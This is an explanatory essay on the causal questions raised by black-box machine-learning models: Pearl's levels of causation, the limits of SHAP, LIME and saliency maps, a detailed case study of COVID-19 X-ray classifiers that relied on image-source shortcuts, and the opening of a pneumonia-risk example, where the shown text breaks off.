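# Why black-box models raise causal questions that transparent models do not settle

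## Black-box models, transparent models and the kinds of "why" question

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. A bank can use one to estimate an applicant's probability of default from their salary, debts and payment history, and a hospital can use one to diagnose a patient from a chest X-ray. Each input variable, such as salary or age, is called a feature. The function also contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the known answers, or labels, in a large collection of past examples. Nobody writes down the rule that leads from an applicant's salary and debts to a refusal, and for many models nobody can work it out afterwards either. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain to people why a model produced a given output.

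The questions people ask about a black-box model are mostly causal, such as whether an applicant's age caused a refusal or what would have changed it. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) centres its survey on such questions and claims that established explanation methods capture only correlations, and so cannot show what a model would have done under other circumstances. That claim is too strong, but much of it holds once we specify what the "why" is about.

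### What makes a model a black box

A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is secret, too complex, or both. If a company keeps its scoring formula secret, the people it scores cannot follow the formula even if it has only six terms. Complexity is harder to overcome because it prevents even the model's owners from following the route. The usual example is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, each combining the results of the layer before. A component is any part of the network, such as a single neuron or a whole layer. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that neural networks are generally more accurate than other models, but their complexity hides the logic of their decisions.

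A black-box model is unreliable in that it may fail without warning. Training favours any pattern that predicts the labels, including shortcuts, which predict them for reasons unrelated to the task. In a case from 2017, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. Test pictures from the same collection carry the same tag, so the classifier scores highly on them but may fail on a horse picture without it. A black-box model is also untrustworthy, which is a separate problem, because nobody can check its grounds even if all its answers are correct. A refused applicant then has no reasons to contest, and a doctor cannot tell whether a diagnosis is well founded or correct by luck.

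Moraffah and colleagues cite an investigation by Angwin and colleagues that found racial bias in the predictions of COMPAS, a widely used criminal risk-assessment tool. They also cite experiments in which a minimal change to an image's pixel values makes a deep network assign it a different label. If a change that no person would notice alters the label, the network is not relying on what a person would rely on, and nobody can say in advance which other images it will mislabel. The European Union's "right to explanation" also gave these concerns some legal weight.

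Today's AI systems are much larger than earlier classifiers and no easier to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, states that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. These models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread information across many neurons, which makes it hard to isolate the part responsible for any one behaviour. Developers therefore cannot give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a given harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. People outside the companies that develop these models face a further obstacle, because the companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data.

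*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers of the most advanced models have since begun to use techniques for examining the inside of a network, both to supplement their tests of whether it behaves as intended and to monitor it while it runs. It is still unclear whether these techniques offer practical advantages over existing ones, and the document describes finding out as the main goal of this research.

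### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

One traditional answer is to do without the black box. A transparent model, which the literature also calls inherently interpretable, is one whose designers built it so that people can read how it computes its output. A decision tree checks one condition at a time ("is the applicant over 25?"), and the path from the top of the tree to its end reads as an if-then rule. A rule list sets out such rules in order of priority, and the first rule that fits the case gives the output. A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

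y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

In a linear model, the sign of a weight gives the direction of a feature's influence, and its size gives the strength if the features are on comparable scales. A generalized additive model replaces each product of weight and feature with a curve, y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), so age might make no difference up to 60 and a large difference after that. Anyone can plot and inspect each curve separately.

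Transparent models such as decision trees and rule sets are readable only while they stay small. With many features, the trees grow deeper and the rules multiply until people can no longer understand them, as Moraffah and colleagues acknowledge. Mumuni and Mumuni add that on complex tasks, more accurate models tend to be less interpretable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for transparent models wherever the stakes are high, disputes this trade-off.

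The other traditional answer is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a finished model's output. Such an explanation can be wrong about the model, and researchers call it faithful when it matches what actually produced the output. LIME, one of the best-known methods, makes many altered copies of a single case by zeroing out some features or blanking patches of an image. It runs the black box on every copy and fits a small, readable model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

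SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between a particular output and the average output. The share is the feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. It is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. Readers can easily mistake these scores for facts about the world. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels to which the score for a class is most sensitive, though some maps have failed basic tests of whether they reflect the model at all.

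### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causation most of this literature uses, sorts questions into three levels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put these in plain terms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Association is about whether A correlates with B, intervention is about whether changing A changes B, and a counterfactual is about whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input.

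A medical example from Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020), in *Causality Learning*, shows how far apart the answers can lie. A scientist wants to know whether a drug helps patients recover. Younger patients are less likely to need the drug, and they are also more likely to recover with or without it. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that the records of 200 patients look like this:

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
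|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 young | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| 100 old | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

The drug looks harmful at the level of association, because 58% of those who took it recovered, compared with 72% of those who did not. Yet in each age group, patients on the drug did better. Age is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. In this case, age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

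An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). If a doctor gave the drug to all 200 patients, 90 of the young and 50 of the old would recover, or 70% overall. If she gave it to nobody, 80 of the young and 40 of the old would recover, or 60%. The drug therefore raises recovery by ten percentage points, although the raw comparison suggested a fourteen-point drop. This calculation is sound only if age is the sole confounder, which cannot be determined from the table.

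One variable can also affect another through a third, called a mediator. If the drug works partly by lowering fever, then fever is a mediator. The drug's total effect is its effect when fever is allowed to change, and its direct effect is what remains when fever is held fixed.

The counterfactual level concerns one case that has already happened. An old patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? A perfect experiment on a million old patients would show that 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it, but it would not answer this question, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

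Answering this question requires a structural causal model, which consists of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved factors, and a probability distribution over those unobserved factors. The drug example has three equations. Age depends only on unobserved factors. Taking the drug depends on age and on a separate set of unobserved factors. Recovery depends on age, the drug and one more unobserved factor. We can suppose that this last factor is the severity of the illness, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that an old patient recovers with the drug if her severity is below 50 and without it if her severity is below 40.

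The computation then takes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction (Karimi, 2026, *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*). Abduction infers the unobserved factors from what happened. She took the drug and recovered, so her severity was below 50. Action changes the variable in question, here from "drug" to "no drug". Prediction recomputes the outcome with the inferred factors unchanged. She would have recovered without the drug if her severity was below 40, which covers 40 of the 50 possible points, so the probability that she would have recovered without it is 80%.

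Another structural causal model also fits the experiment's recovery rates of 50% with the drug and 40% without it. In this model, one bodily factor determines whether a patient would recover with the drug, and a second, unrelated factor determines whether she would recover without it. Her recovery on the drug is therefore no guide to the second factor, and the probability that she would have recovered without the drug is 40%. Other models that fit the experiment equally well give any figure from 0 to 80%. This probability is not identifiable, meaning that the available data and assumptions do not fix it to a single value. Joshi and colleagues state the general rule that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the level above it.

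### What a "why" can be about

The levels distinguish kinds of question but not what a question is about, and discussions of explanation often go wrong on the second point. Suppose the hospital trains a model on these records to predict recovery, and the model predicts a poor chance for one patient. Someone who asks "why?" may want to know which of the model's inputs, the entries on the form, led to this number. If the model is a neural network, they may want to know how one of its components affected the output. A doctor is more likely to be asking about the patient, and to want to know what outside the model makes her recovery unlikely, or what produced the facts on the form. An auditor might want to know how the training records shaped the model, and whether training it on another hospital's records would have changed the prediction.

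Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, draws a similar distinction. He argues that knowing what caused a model to give one output rather than another differs from knowing the causal structure of a physical system the model represents. It also differs from knowing how the real features behind the inputs, such as income and postcode, affect one another, and from knowing what a person can control. He treats causal understanding as a matter of degree. Someone who correctly identifies one cause of an output has partial causal understanding, and full understanding requires identifying every cause without naming anything that isn't a cause.

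Whether a feature is causally relevant can depend on whether the outcome is the model's output or what actually happens. *Null importance* (2026) defines the causal relevance of a feature as the largest difference that setting it to one value rather than another can make to the distribution of an outcome Y. If no setting makes any difference, the feature is causally null. If the hospital's model uses only whether the patient took the drug, age is causally null for the model's output, even though it matters more to actual recovery than anything else in the records. A report that "age has no effect" would therefore mislead anyone who did not know which outcome its author meant.

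Karimi instead sorts the whole field of explainable AI into six questions. Two concern the data: what explains its distribution (Q1), and what underlying factors generate it (Q2). Two concern the model: how it transforms inputs into outputs (Q3), and how its internal mechanisms function (Q4). The last two concern single decisions: why the model makes a specific decision for a given input (Q5), and why the decision would differ if the input had been different (Q6). These six questions can be grouped under the division by subject as follows.

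| What the "why" is about | Example from the hospital | Karimi's questions |
|---|---|---|
| How an input affects the output | Would the prediction change if the form said "no drug"? | Q3 in general, Q5 and Q6 for one case |
| How a component affects the output | Would it change if this neuron were silent? | Q4 |
| How something in the world affects the inputs or the real outcome | Does the drug help patients recover? | Q1 and Q2 |
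| How training data shaped the model | Would it change if the records held no old patients? | None |

The empty cell in the last row is a real gap, since biased records are one of the most common worries about these systems. The way Karimi matches his questions to Pearl's levels is also somewhat strained. He treats the two questions about data as observational, the two about the model as interventional and the two about decisions as counterfactual. But what generates the data is a causal question, and observation alone often cannot settle it, as he acknowledges when discussing the difficulties of discovering causes. A patient's question about her own recovery is also counterfactual, though it doesn't involve a model.

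Karimi mainly argues that explanation needs the true causal model. He proves two theorems. The first is that this model, if one had it, would be enough to answer all six questions. The second is that it is necessary, since anyone who works from a model that differs from it in even one equation will get at least one of the six wrong. The second theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines an "accurate and complete" answer as one that agrees exactly with the true model, and he assumes that any two candidate models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. He anticipates the charge of tautology and presents the result as an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people try to approximate but do not have.

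In practice, it matters more which of two causal models Karimi means. For questions about the world, the causal model describes how incomes, illnesses and treatments affect one another. Finding it is very hard, because hidden common causes can mislead the search and even unlimited observational data is often consistent with several causal graphs. For questions about a neural network, the causal model is the network itself, with its layers as the variables. The developer already has this model, exact and complete, but it consists of billions of small steps, so Karimi calls for methods that group them into a few variables a person can understand. He allows that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or anomalies. He also reports a dissenting view that people explain things through objects and forces, in ways that equations over a fixed set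 of variables capture poorly.

### What running the model settles

Moraffah and colleagues claim in their survey that traditional methods can explain how a model reached an existing decision on an observed case but not what it would have decided in an alternative situation. Their examples from credit are whether race or gender caused the system to reject an applicant, and whether it would have made the same decision had those features been different. Traditional frameworks, they write, "cannot estimate how altering a feature or a component" would change the predictions. Xu and colleagues similarly argue, in the same year, that traditional interpretability is about association and that causal methods are needed to go further.

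If a model involves no randomness, a counterfactual question about its output can be answered by changing the feature and running the model again. Unlike a patient, who lives only once, the model can process the same form repeatedly with every other entry unchanged, and nothing unobserved remains for abduction to infer. For a linear model, even the second run is unnecessary. If the weight on missed payments is −8, one fewer missed payment raises the score by 8 for every applicant, which anyone can work out on paper. A rule list can also be traced by hand. Transparent models therefore handle questions about changed inputs about as well as anything could.

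In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The two are normally the same, but someone can enter a salary that the applicant does not have. The inputs trivially cause the output, because the program computes the output from them. That is the only causal knowledge needed to predict what the output would be if some inputs took other values. How salary and age affect each other outside the computer is irrelevant to this prediction.

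Their paper also shows what goes wrong when an explanation method treats this question about intervention as one about observation. Suppose a model returns its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, both features are 0 or 1, equally often, and always equal to each other. For the input (1, 1), the actual output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves a difference of ½ to explain. Suppose the method computes Shapley values from observation. Learning that the second feature is 1 reveals that the first is also 1, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1, and the second feature is credited with ½ when it is considered first. When it is considered after the first feature, it adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the second feature receives a credit of ¼, even though the model ignores it.

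Now suppose the method computes the expected outputs by intervention, setting the second input to 1 and drawing the first from its usual distribution. The expected output stays at ½, so the second input correctly gets zero credit. Janzing and colleagues use this point to criticize the theoretical justification of SHAP, which used observational expectations. The SHAP software mostly avoided the problem because it approximated those expectations with interventional ones to save computation.

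At least some of the traditional interpretability tools are interventional. LIME runs an experiment, altering inputs and measuring how the model's output changes. Saliency maps measure the response to very small changes. The survey also lists influence functions as a traditional method, although they answer a what-if question by estimating how a prediction would have changed if a given example had been missing from the training data. The survey itself assigns questions about a model trained on other inputs to causal interpretability.

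The causal methods that Moraffah and colleagues contrast with these fall into four families. The first estimates the effect of a model's components on its decision, for instance by setting a neuron to a value α, averaging the output, and subtracting a baseline. The second generates counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The third addresses fairness. Under its best-known criterion, from Kusner and colleagues, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. The fourth uses interpretability to check causal relationships that researchers have discovered from data. The first two families mostly run the model under changed conditions, as LIME does. The survey's claim holds up for the other two, which need something that running the model cannot provide.

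### What running the model leaves open

The hospital's simplest model is completely transparent. It uses one feature, whether the patient took the drug, and predicts a 58% chance of recovery for patients who did and 72% for those who did not. Changing the entry from "drug" to "no drug" raises the prediction by fourteen points. This describes the model exactly, but it would be dangerous as advice to a patient, because stopping the drug would lower her actual chance of recovery by ten points.

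Suppose the hospital adds age as a second feature. The new model returns 50% for an old patient with the drug and 40% without it. This difference now matches the drug's real effect because age is the only confounder in the invented data. If the sicker patients of each age had been more likely to take the drug, the second model would also be wrong about the drug's effect, though just as transparent. A reader could not tell which situation the hospital was in even by studying every line of either model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same point about data, noting that a model can learn the expected outcome given some features fairly easily, but that expectations under intervention are harder to obtain and match the learned ones only in some cases.

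A linear model's weights specify exactly how it computes its output, even when features are correlated or confounders are present. Correlation and confounding instead undermine inferences from the weights to anything outside the model. Mumuni and Mumuni conflate these two matters when they warn that correlated features and confounders undermine the reading of the weights.

A related difficulty arises when a change to a model's input represents a change in a person's life. A model accepts any combination of values, including ones that no person could have, such as an age of 20 with thirty years of employment. Real features also often change together. An applicant who earns more will probably also save more, so a raise affects her credit score partly through her savings. Editing the salary field alone gives the direct effect on the score. Finding the total effect requires knowing how salary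 affects savings, a fact about the economy that the model does not contain. This matters for recourse, the actions a person can take to obtain a better decision. A counterfactual explanation may name a change to the form that would flip the output, but whether the applicant can make that change, and what else would change with it, depend on her circumstances.

A concept is a property people can name, such as "smiling", that need not be an input variable. A face classifier, for example, takes in pixels, so it has no "smiling" field to edit. Running the classifier on an altered picture is easy, but to find out what it would have output had the person smiled, someone must first decide how a smile would have changed every pixel, and whether the light or the tilt of the head would have stayed the same.

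Rerunning a model can answer more questions about its components than the survey suggests. Researchers can set a neuron in a network to zero and run it again, and the result is exact for that input and that setting. But the conclusions they can draw are limited. Joshi and colleagues point out that if changing a component changes the behaviour, the component is enough to shift the output, but other routes through the network may have the same effect, and the finding may not carry over to other inputs. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models, they compared the level of the evidence with the level of the wording. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. That result depends on how one maps verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto Pearl's levels, and the paper attributes the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable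 findings.

All of this assumes that the person asking can run the model, which a loan applicant usually cannot do. She sees one output for one input. If the lender keeps the system private, she cannot find out what a different input would produce, however simple the formula is. Transparency in the sense of a readable design helps her only if she is given access to that design.

Researchers can also test questions about training data by deleting the records in question, retraining the model and comparing the results. This takes minutes for a small model but is not feasible for the largest, since a state-of-the-art general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Influence functions, a classic method from robust statistics, avoid retraining by estimating from the finished model how its parameters would have shifted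 without a given example. Moraffah and colleagues report that when Koh and Liang, who had proposed a way to approximate influence functions for machine-learning models, removed large groups of examples, the estimated and actual effects were correlated. Such estimates may be good enough to show an auditor which records deserve a closer look, but they fall well short of the exact answer that comes from running a model again on a changed input.

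## X-ray classifiers for COVID-19: what did the model rely on?

In the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups trained many neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, and they often reported accuracies well over 90%. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee argued in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) that such networks mostly recognised where a picture came from. This claim is about how the input affects the output, so anyone who can run the model can test it. But they have to decide which of an X-ray's tens of thousands of pixels to change, and what to change them to.

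### How the data invited a shortcut

Large collections with X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients were scarce, so developers often took the positives from one source and the negatives from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this practice in their Dataset I. It contains 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, all negative, and 408 from GitHub-COVID, which collects images from scientific papers and websites. Of the GitHub-COVID images, 312 were of COVID-19 patients, so that collection supplied all the positives, while almost all the negatives came from the hospital.

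The source of an image is a confounder here because it determines both the label and incidental details, such as the patient's position and the style of the "L" or "R" that marks a side of the body. In a statement from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek used the term "worst-case confounding" for data in which all the positives come from one dataset and all the negatives from another. A network that detects the disease and a network that detects the source would then get the same training labels right. More images from the same two sources could not distinguish the two networks.

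For comparison, the researchers assembled Dataset II from a single Spanish region, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts. The match was still imperfect, because the 96,270 negatives came from one hospital in Valencia and the 1,596 positives came from several hospitals in the surrounding system, over different periods.

The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a network design common in earlier COVID-19 papers, on each dataset and tested it on unseen images from both. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The networks trained on Dataset I scored 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on Dataset II. Those trained on Dataset II scored 0.995 on new images from their own sources and 0.70 on Dataset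 I. The Allen School's statement that accuracy fell by half is loose, since for the networks trained on Dataset I, the margin over guessing roughly halved, from 0.49 to 0.26. The margin shrank even more for those trained on the supposedly cleaner Dataset II.

The networks' complexity probably did not cause the drop, since two simpler models scored only between 0.49 and 0.70 on the dataset they had not trained on. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This makes it unlikely that the drop arose because the GitHub-COVID images showed more visible disease than the Spanish ones, some of which came from patients counted as positive on a laboratory test alone. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, but the scores could not show which ones the networks used.

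### Saliency maps and generated images

To find the shortcuts, the researchers first computed saliency maps with a method named Expected Gradients. It gives pixel i of an X-ray x the score

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output, x′ is a reference image drawn from the negative training images, and α runs from 0 to 1. The method blends gradually from the reference image to the X-ray. Along the way it records how sensitive the output is to the pixel, and it multiplies that sensitivity by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images.

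Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the side markers, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, or arrows that appear only in GitHub-COVID. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

The saliency maps are good grounds for suspicion because they are computed from the network's own derivatives. But a highlighted corner could matter because of the shoulder in it, its brightness or a black border. The scores behind the maps are also averaged over blends of two patients' images, which no X-ray machine would produce. They do not show what the network would output after any particular realistic change, such as replacing a marker with one in another style.

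The second method used a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones, which makes the generated images more realistic. To discourage needless changes, the training penalizes differences between an original image and the version produced by converting it and then converting it back. The CycleGAN changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would. It also often added or removed markers and annotations, and it altered the brightness of the image borders.

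A CycleGAN learns from the two sets of images without using the classifiers, so its changes show how the sets differ, including any differences the classifiers ignored. The researchers therefore fed the generated images to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. They concluded that the CycleGAN had altered most of the features the classifiers used. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because lungs, markers and borders all changed together, and a classifier that relied only on the lungs would also have assigned the images to the new class.

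### Editing one thing at a time

Editing the images directly avoids this problem. The researchers took one positive and one negative image and swapped their side markers. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where the shoulders in positive images tended to be. The networks output log odds, which convert to probabilities as follows.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
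|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative image move to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

In Pearl's notation, this edit is do(marker = the other style). Every other pixel stays fixed, so only the edit can account for the change in output. The edit therefore tests a cause that the map only suggests, although the researchers used the map to choose the edit. The table also shows how much each feature mattered in these images. A foreign marker moved the negative image from near certainty to about even odds, while the positive image stayed positive, so something besides the marker was also supporting the positive image's score.

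Pasting anything into an X-ray might affect a network's output, so as a control the researchers repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and for each of the other two edits, only four of the 1,000 patches had a larger effect. But most random patches contain soft tissue and no sharp white lettering, so exchanging markers between two negative images would have been a stricter control. The results also describe individual images and do not show how much of the overall AUC depends on markers.

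DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They reason that half of it did not transfer to the other dataset, and that part of what did transfer may come from shortcuts that work in both datasets. Networks could identify a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, with an AUC of at least 0.94 on the other dataset. If more men than women among the patients had COVID-19 everywhere, a classifier could score well in a new hospital by recognising men. This shows that the shortcut was available, but nobody edited a patient's apparent sex to test whether the COVID-19 networks used it.

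### Do saliency maps depend on the network?

An edge detector outlines the sharp transitions in an image without using any model, yet its output can look much like a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a randomisation test to tell the two apart. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another starting from the output, and recomputed the map at each step. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that barely changes cannot be explaining it. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

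The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, while Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. GradCAM highlights coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop discards negative gradients during backpropagation, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the GradCAM map.

Integrated Gradients, which Expected Gradients extends, had a mixed result. After many blocks had been scrambled, its map still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The outline remained because the method multiplies each sensitivity by the pixel's own value, and a picture multiplied by noise still looks like the picture. Expected Gradients multiplies in a similar way, so recognisable anatomy in a COVID-19 map is weak evidence that the map is faithful.

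DeGrave and colleagues knew of doubts about saliency maps, including a finding that maps for medical classifiers often miss the diseased area. They suspected that the maps were right and that the classifiers were ignoring the disease. In 100 images, they replaced the top 10% of pixels by saliency score with the corresponding pixels from an average positive image. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The maps therefore carried information about these networks, though comparison with random pixels is a weak test.

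Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticise the randomisation test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network and an untrained one may both respond mainly to it. Their maps will then match even if the saliency method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always matched the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso. Maps of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while maps of an untrained network covered both halves. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed the randomisation test on these tasks.

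Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder because it shapes both the trained network and the test images. That label is debatable, since the task doesn't influence the experimenter's choice between the trained and scrambled networks. They are still right that how much a map changes depends on the task. They accept that a map unaffected by the model is useless for explaining it, but think the test is too weak to rank one method above another. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a later review, repeats the original conclusion that Guided Backprop is independent of the model's parameters. That cannot be true in general if training changes Guided Backprop's maps of the espresso.

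Both papers give anyone inspecting X-rays reason for caution. The lungs fill the middle of nearly every chest image, much as the digit fills its picture, so a map that highlights them may depend little on what the network learned.

### Changing the training data

Edits and maps examine a finished network, while retraining the same design on different data can show how the data shaped it. In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) did this with four standard designs. One training set, BIMCV, drew its positives and negatives from the same 11 medical centres in the Valencian region during the same weeks of 2020. The other, COVIDx, took all its negatives from one repository and its positives from five others. The researchers then made two more sets by pairing the positives of each with the negatives of the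 other.

They reported precision, the share of images the network labelled positive that were positive, and recall, the share of positive images that the network found. The ranges below cover the results from the different designs. The COVIDx rows include COVID-Net, a network built for this task, which they downloaded already trained.

| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
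| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDx | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDx | BIMCV | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41–0.55 |
| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |

Networks trained on BIMCV had about the same mediocre performance on images from BIMCV and from elsewhere, while those trained on COVIDx performed very well only on images from COVIDx. This comparison alone does not isolate the effect of mixing image sources, because the two collections also differ in their patients and in how carefully their labels were checked.

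The last two rows are more informative because the sources changed places between training and testing: the collection that had supplied the positives now supplied the negatives. In the fifth row, the networks missed at least 92% of the infected patients. In the sixth, recall looks tolerable, but precision was low. Because the test set held equal numbers of positives and negatives, this implies that the networks also labelled more than 90% of the negatives as positive. A network that had learned to recognise the source would make these errors, which learning only the disease would not explain.

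Dhont and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which mostly highlighted areas outside the lungs, often where text can appear. To remove these cues, they blacked out everything outside the lungs and retrained the networks. The COVIDx networks still scored highly on their own sources (precision 0.95 to 0.98) and poorly on BIMCV (0.61 to 0.63). The researchers attribute the remaining bias to overall differences in the images, such as contrast and noise. The outline of the lungs, which remained visible, might also carry some information about the source.

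This is consistent with the marker edits. Exchanging markers showed that they affected the output of particular trained networks, while training without markers produced new networks that relied on another shortcut in the same data. A developer who removes each shortcut that an edit reveals may therefore never eliminate them all, as long as source and disease still coincide.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) supports the suspicion about contrast. It uses networks called "shortcut detectives", each of which tests a dataset for a particular image property. The property counts as a shortcut if its detective can separate the positives from the negatives. By this test, sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. The method can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but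 not whether a given network uses it.

Janizek similarly said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new network designs had made little difference, while better data had made a great deal. He and DeGrave recommend that each hospital in a study contribute both positives and negatives. In their Dataset II, the positives and negatives came from the same region but from different hospitals and periods, which may explain why a shared region was not enough.

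### What a readable model could have done

A linear model is useful to a reader when each feature means the same thing in every case, as missed payments do on loan forms. But a pixel in a fixed position may show lung in one X-ray, a rib in the next and the letter "R" in a third, so even the full list of weights from a linear model fitted to pixels would explain almost nothing.

For their simplest model, DeGrave and colleagues ran each X-ray through a network trained on everyday photographs and fitted a logistic regression to the 1,024 numbers from its second-to-last layer, rather than to raw pixels. Anyone can check the regression's weighted sum, but its inputs do not correspond to named features of the image. The regression also generalised no better than the full network.

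*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes another approach, presenting an image classifier designed so that people can read its decision patch by patch. The paper still reports the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, in which scrambling the weights changed the maps greatly. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. For an X-ray, a model of this kind might show that the top left corner raised the score. The reader would still have to edit the image to find out whether the marker or the shoulder was responsible.

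A rule list could have exposed the shortcut immediately if somebody had recorded marker style, shoulder position and image source as features. A first rule such as "if the marker has style A, predict COVID-19" would have alarmed any radiologist. But anyone who thinks to record these features already suspects them, and no one is likely to list contrast and noise. Models that predict from named concepts, such as cloudiness in the lungs, also depend on someone thinking to name the right ones, and they need a network to detect them.

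The networks in these studies are now several years old, and their scores don't show how well current medical systems perform. Even in 2021, DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". Some researchers still judge a model by its maps, however. A review from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, credits COVID-19 imaging systems with "excellent interpretability" because their attention mechanisms, which weight parts of the image, highlight the diseased regions. It treats this as reliable support for doctors' decisions. Dhont and colleagues trained networks on COVIDx images with everything but the lungs blacked out. Maps of these networks would probably look just as reassuring, because only the lungs were left to highlight, but the networks still did poorly on patients from elsewhere.

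## A pneumonia risk model: why does asthma lower the predicted risk?

Hospital records, unlike X-rays, consist of named features such as age, temperature and a history of asthma, so researchers can fit a transparent model to them directly. In the mid-1990s, a large research project used such records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and spares them hospital infections. One of the project's models contained the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they wanted to know where the rule came from and whether anyone could safely act on it.

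### A rule that looked wrong

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods. They built each model from the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others, using only findings from the patient's first examination. The project also used a program that learns if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support*, explain that a doctor should be able to work through a useful model on paper, and that the model should very rarely recommend home treatment for someone who belonged in hospital.

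The most accurate models were neural networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one pneumonia dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. On a second dataset, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

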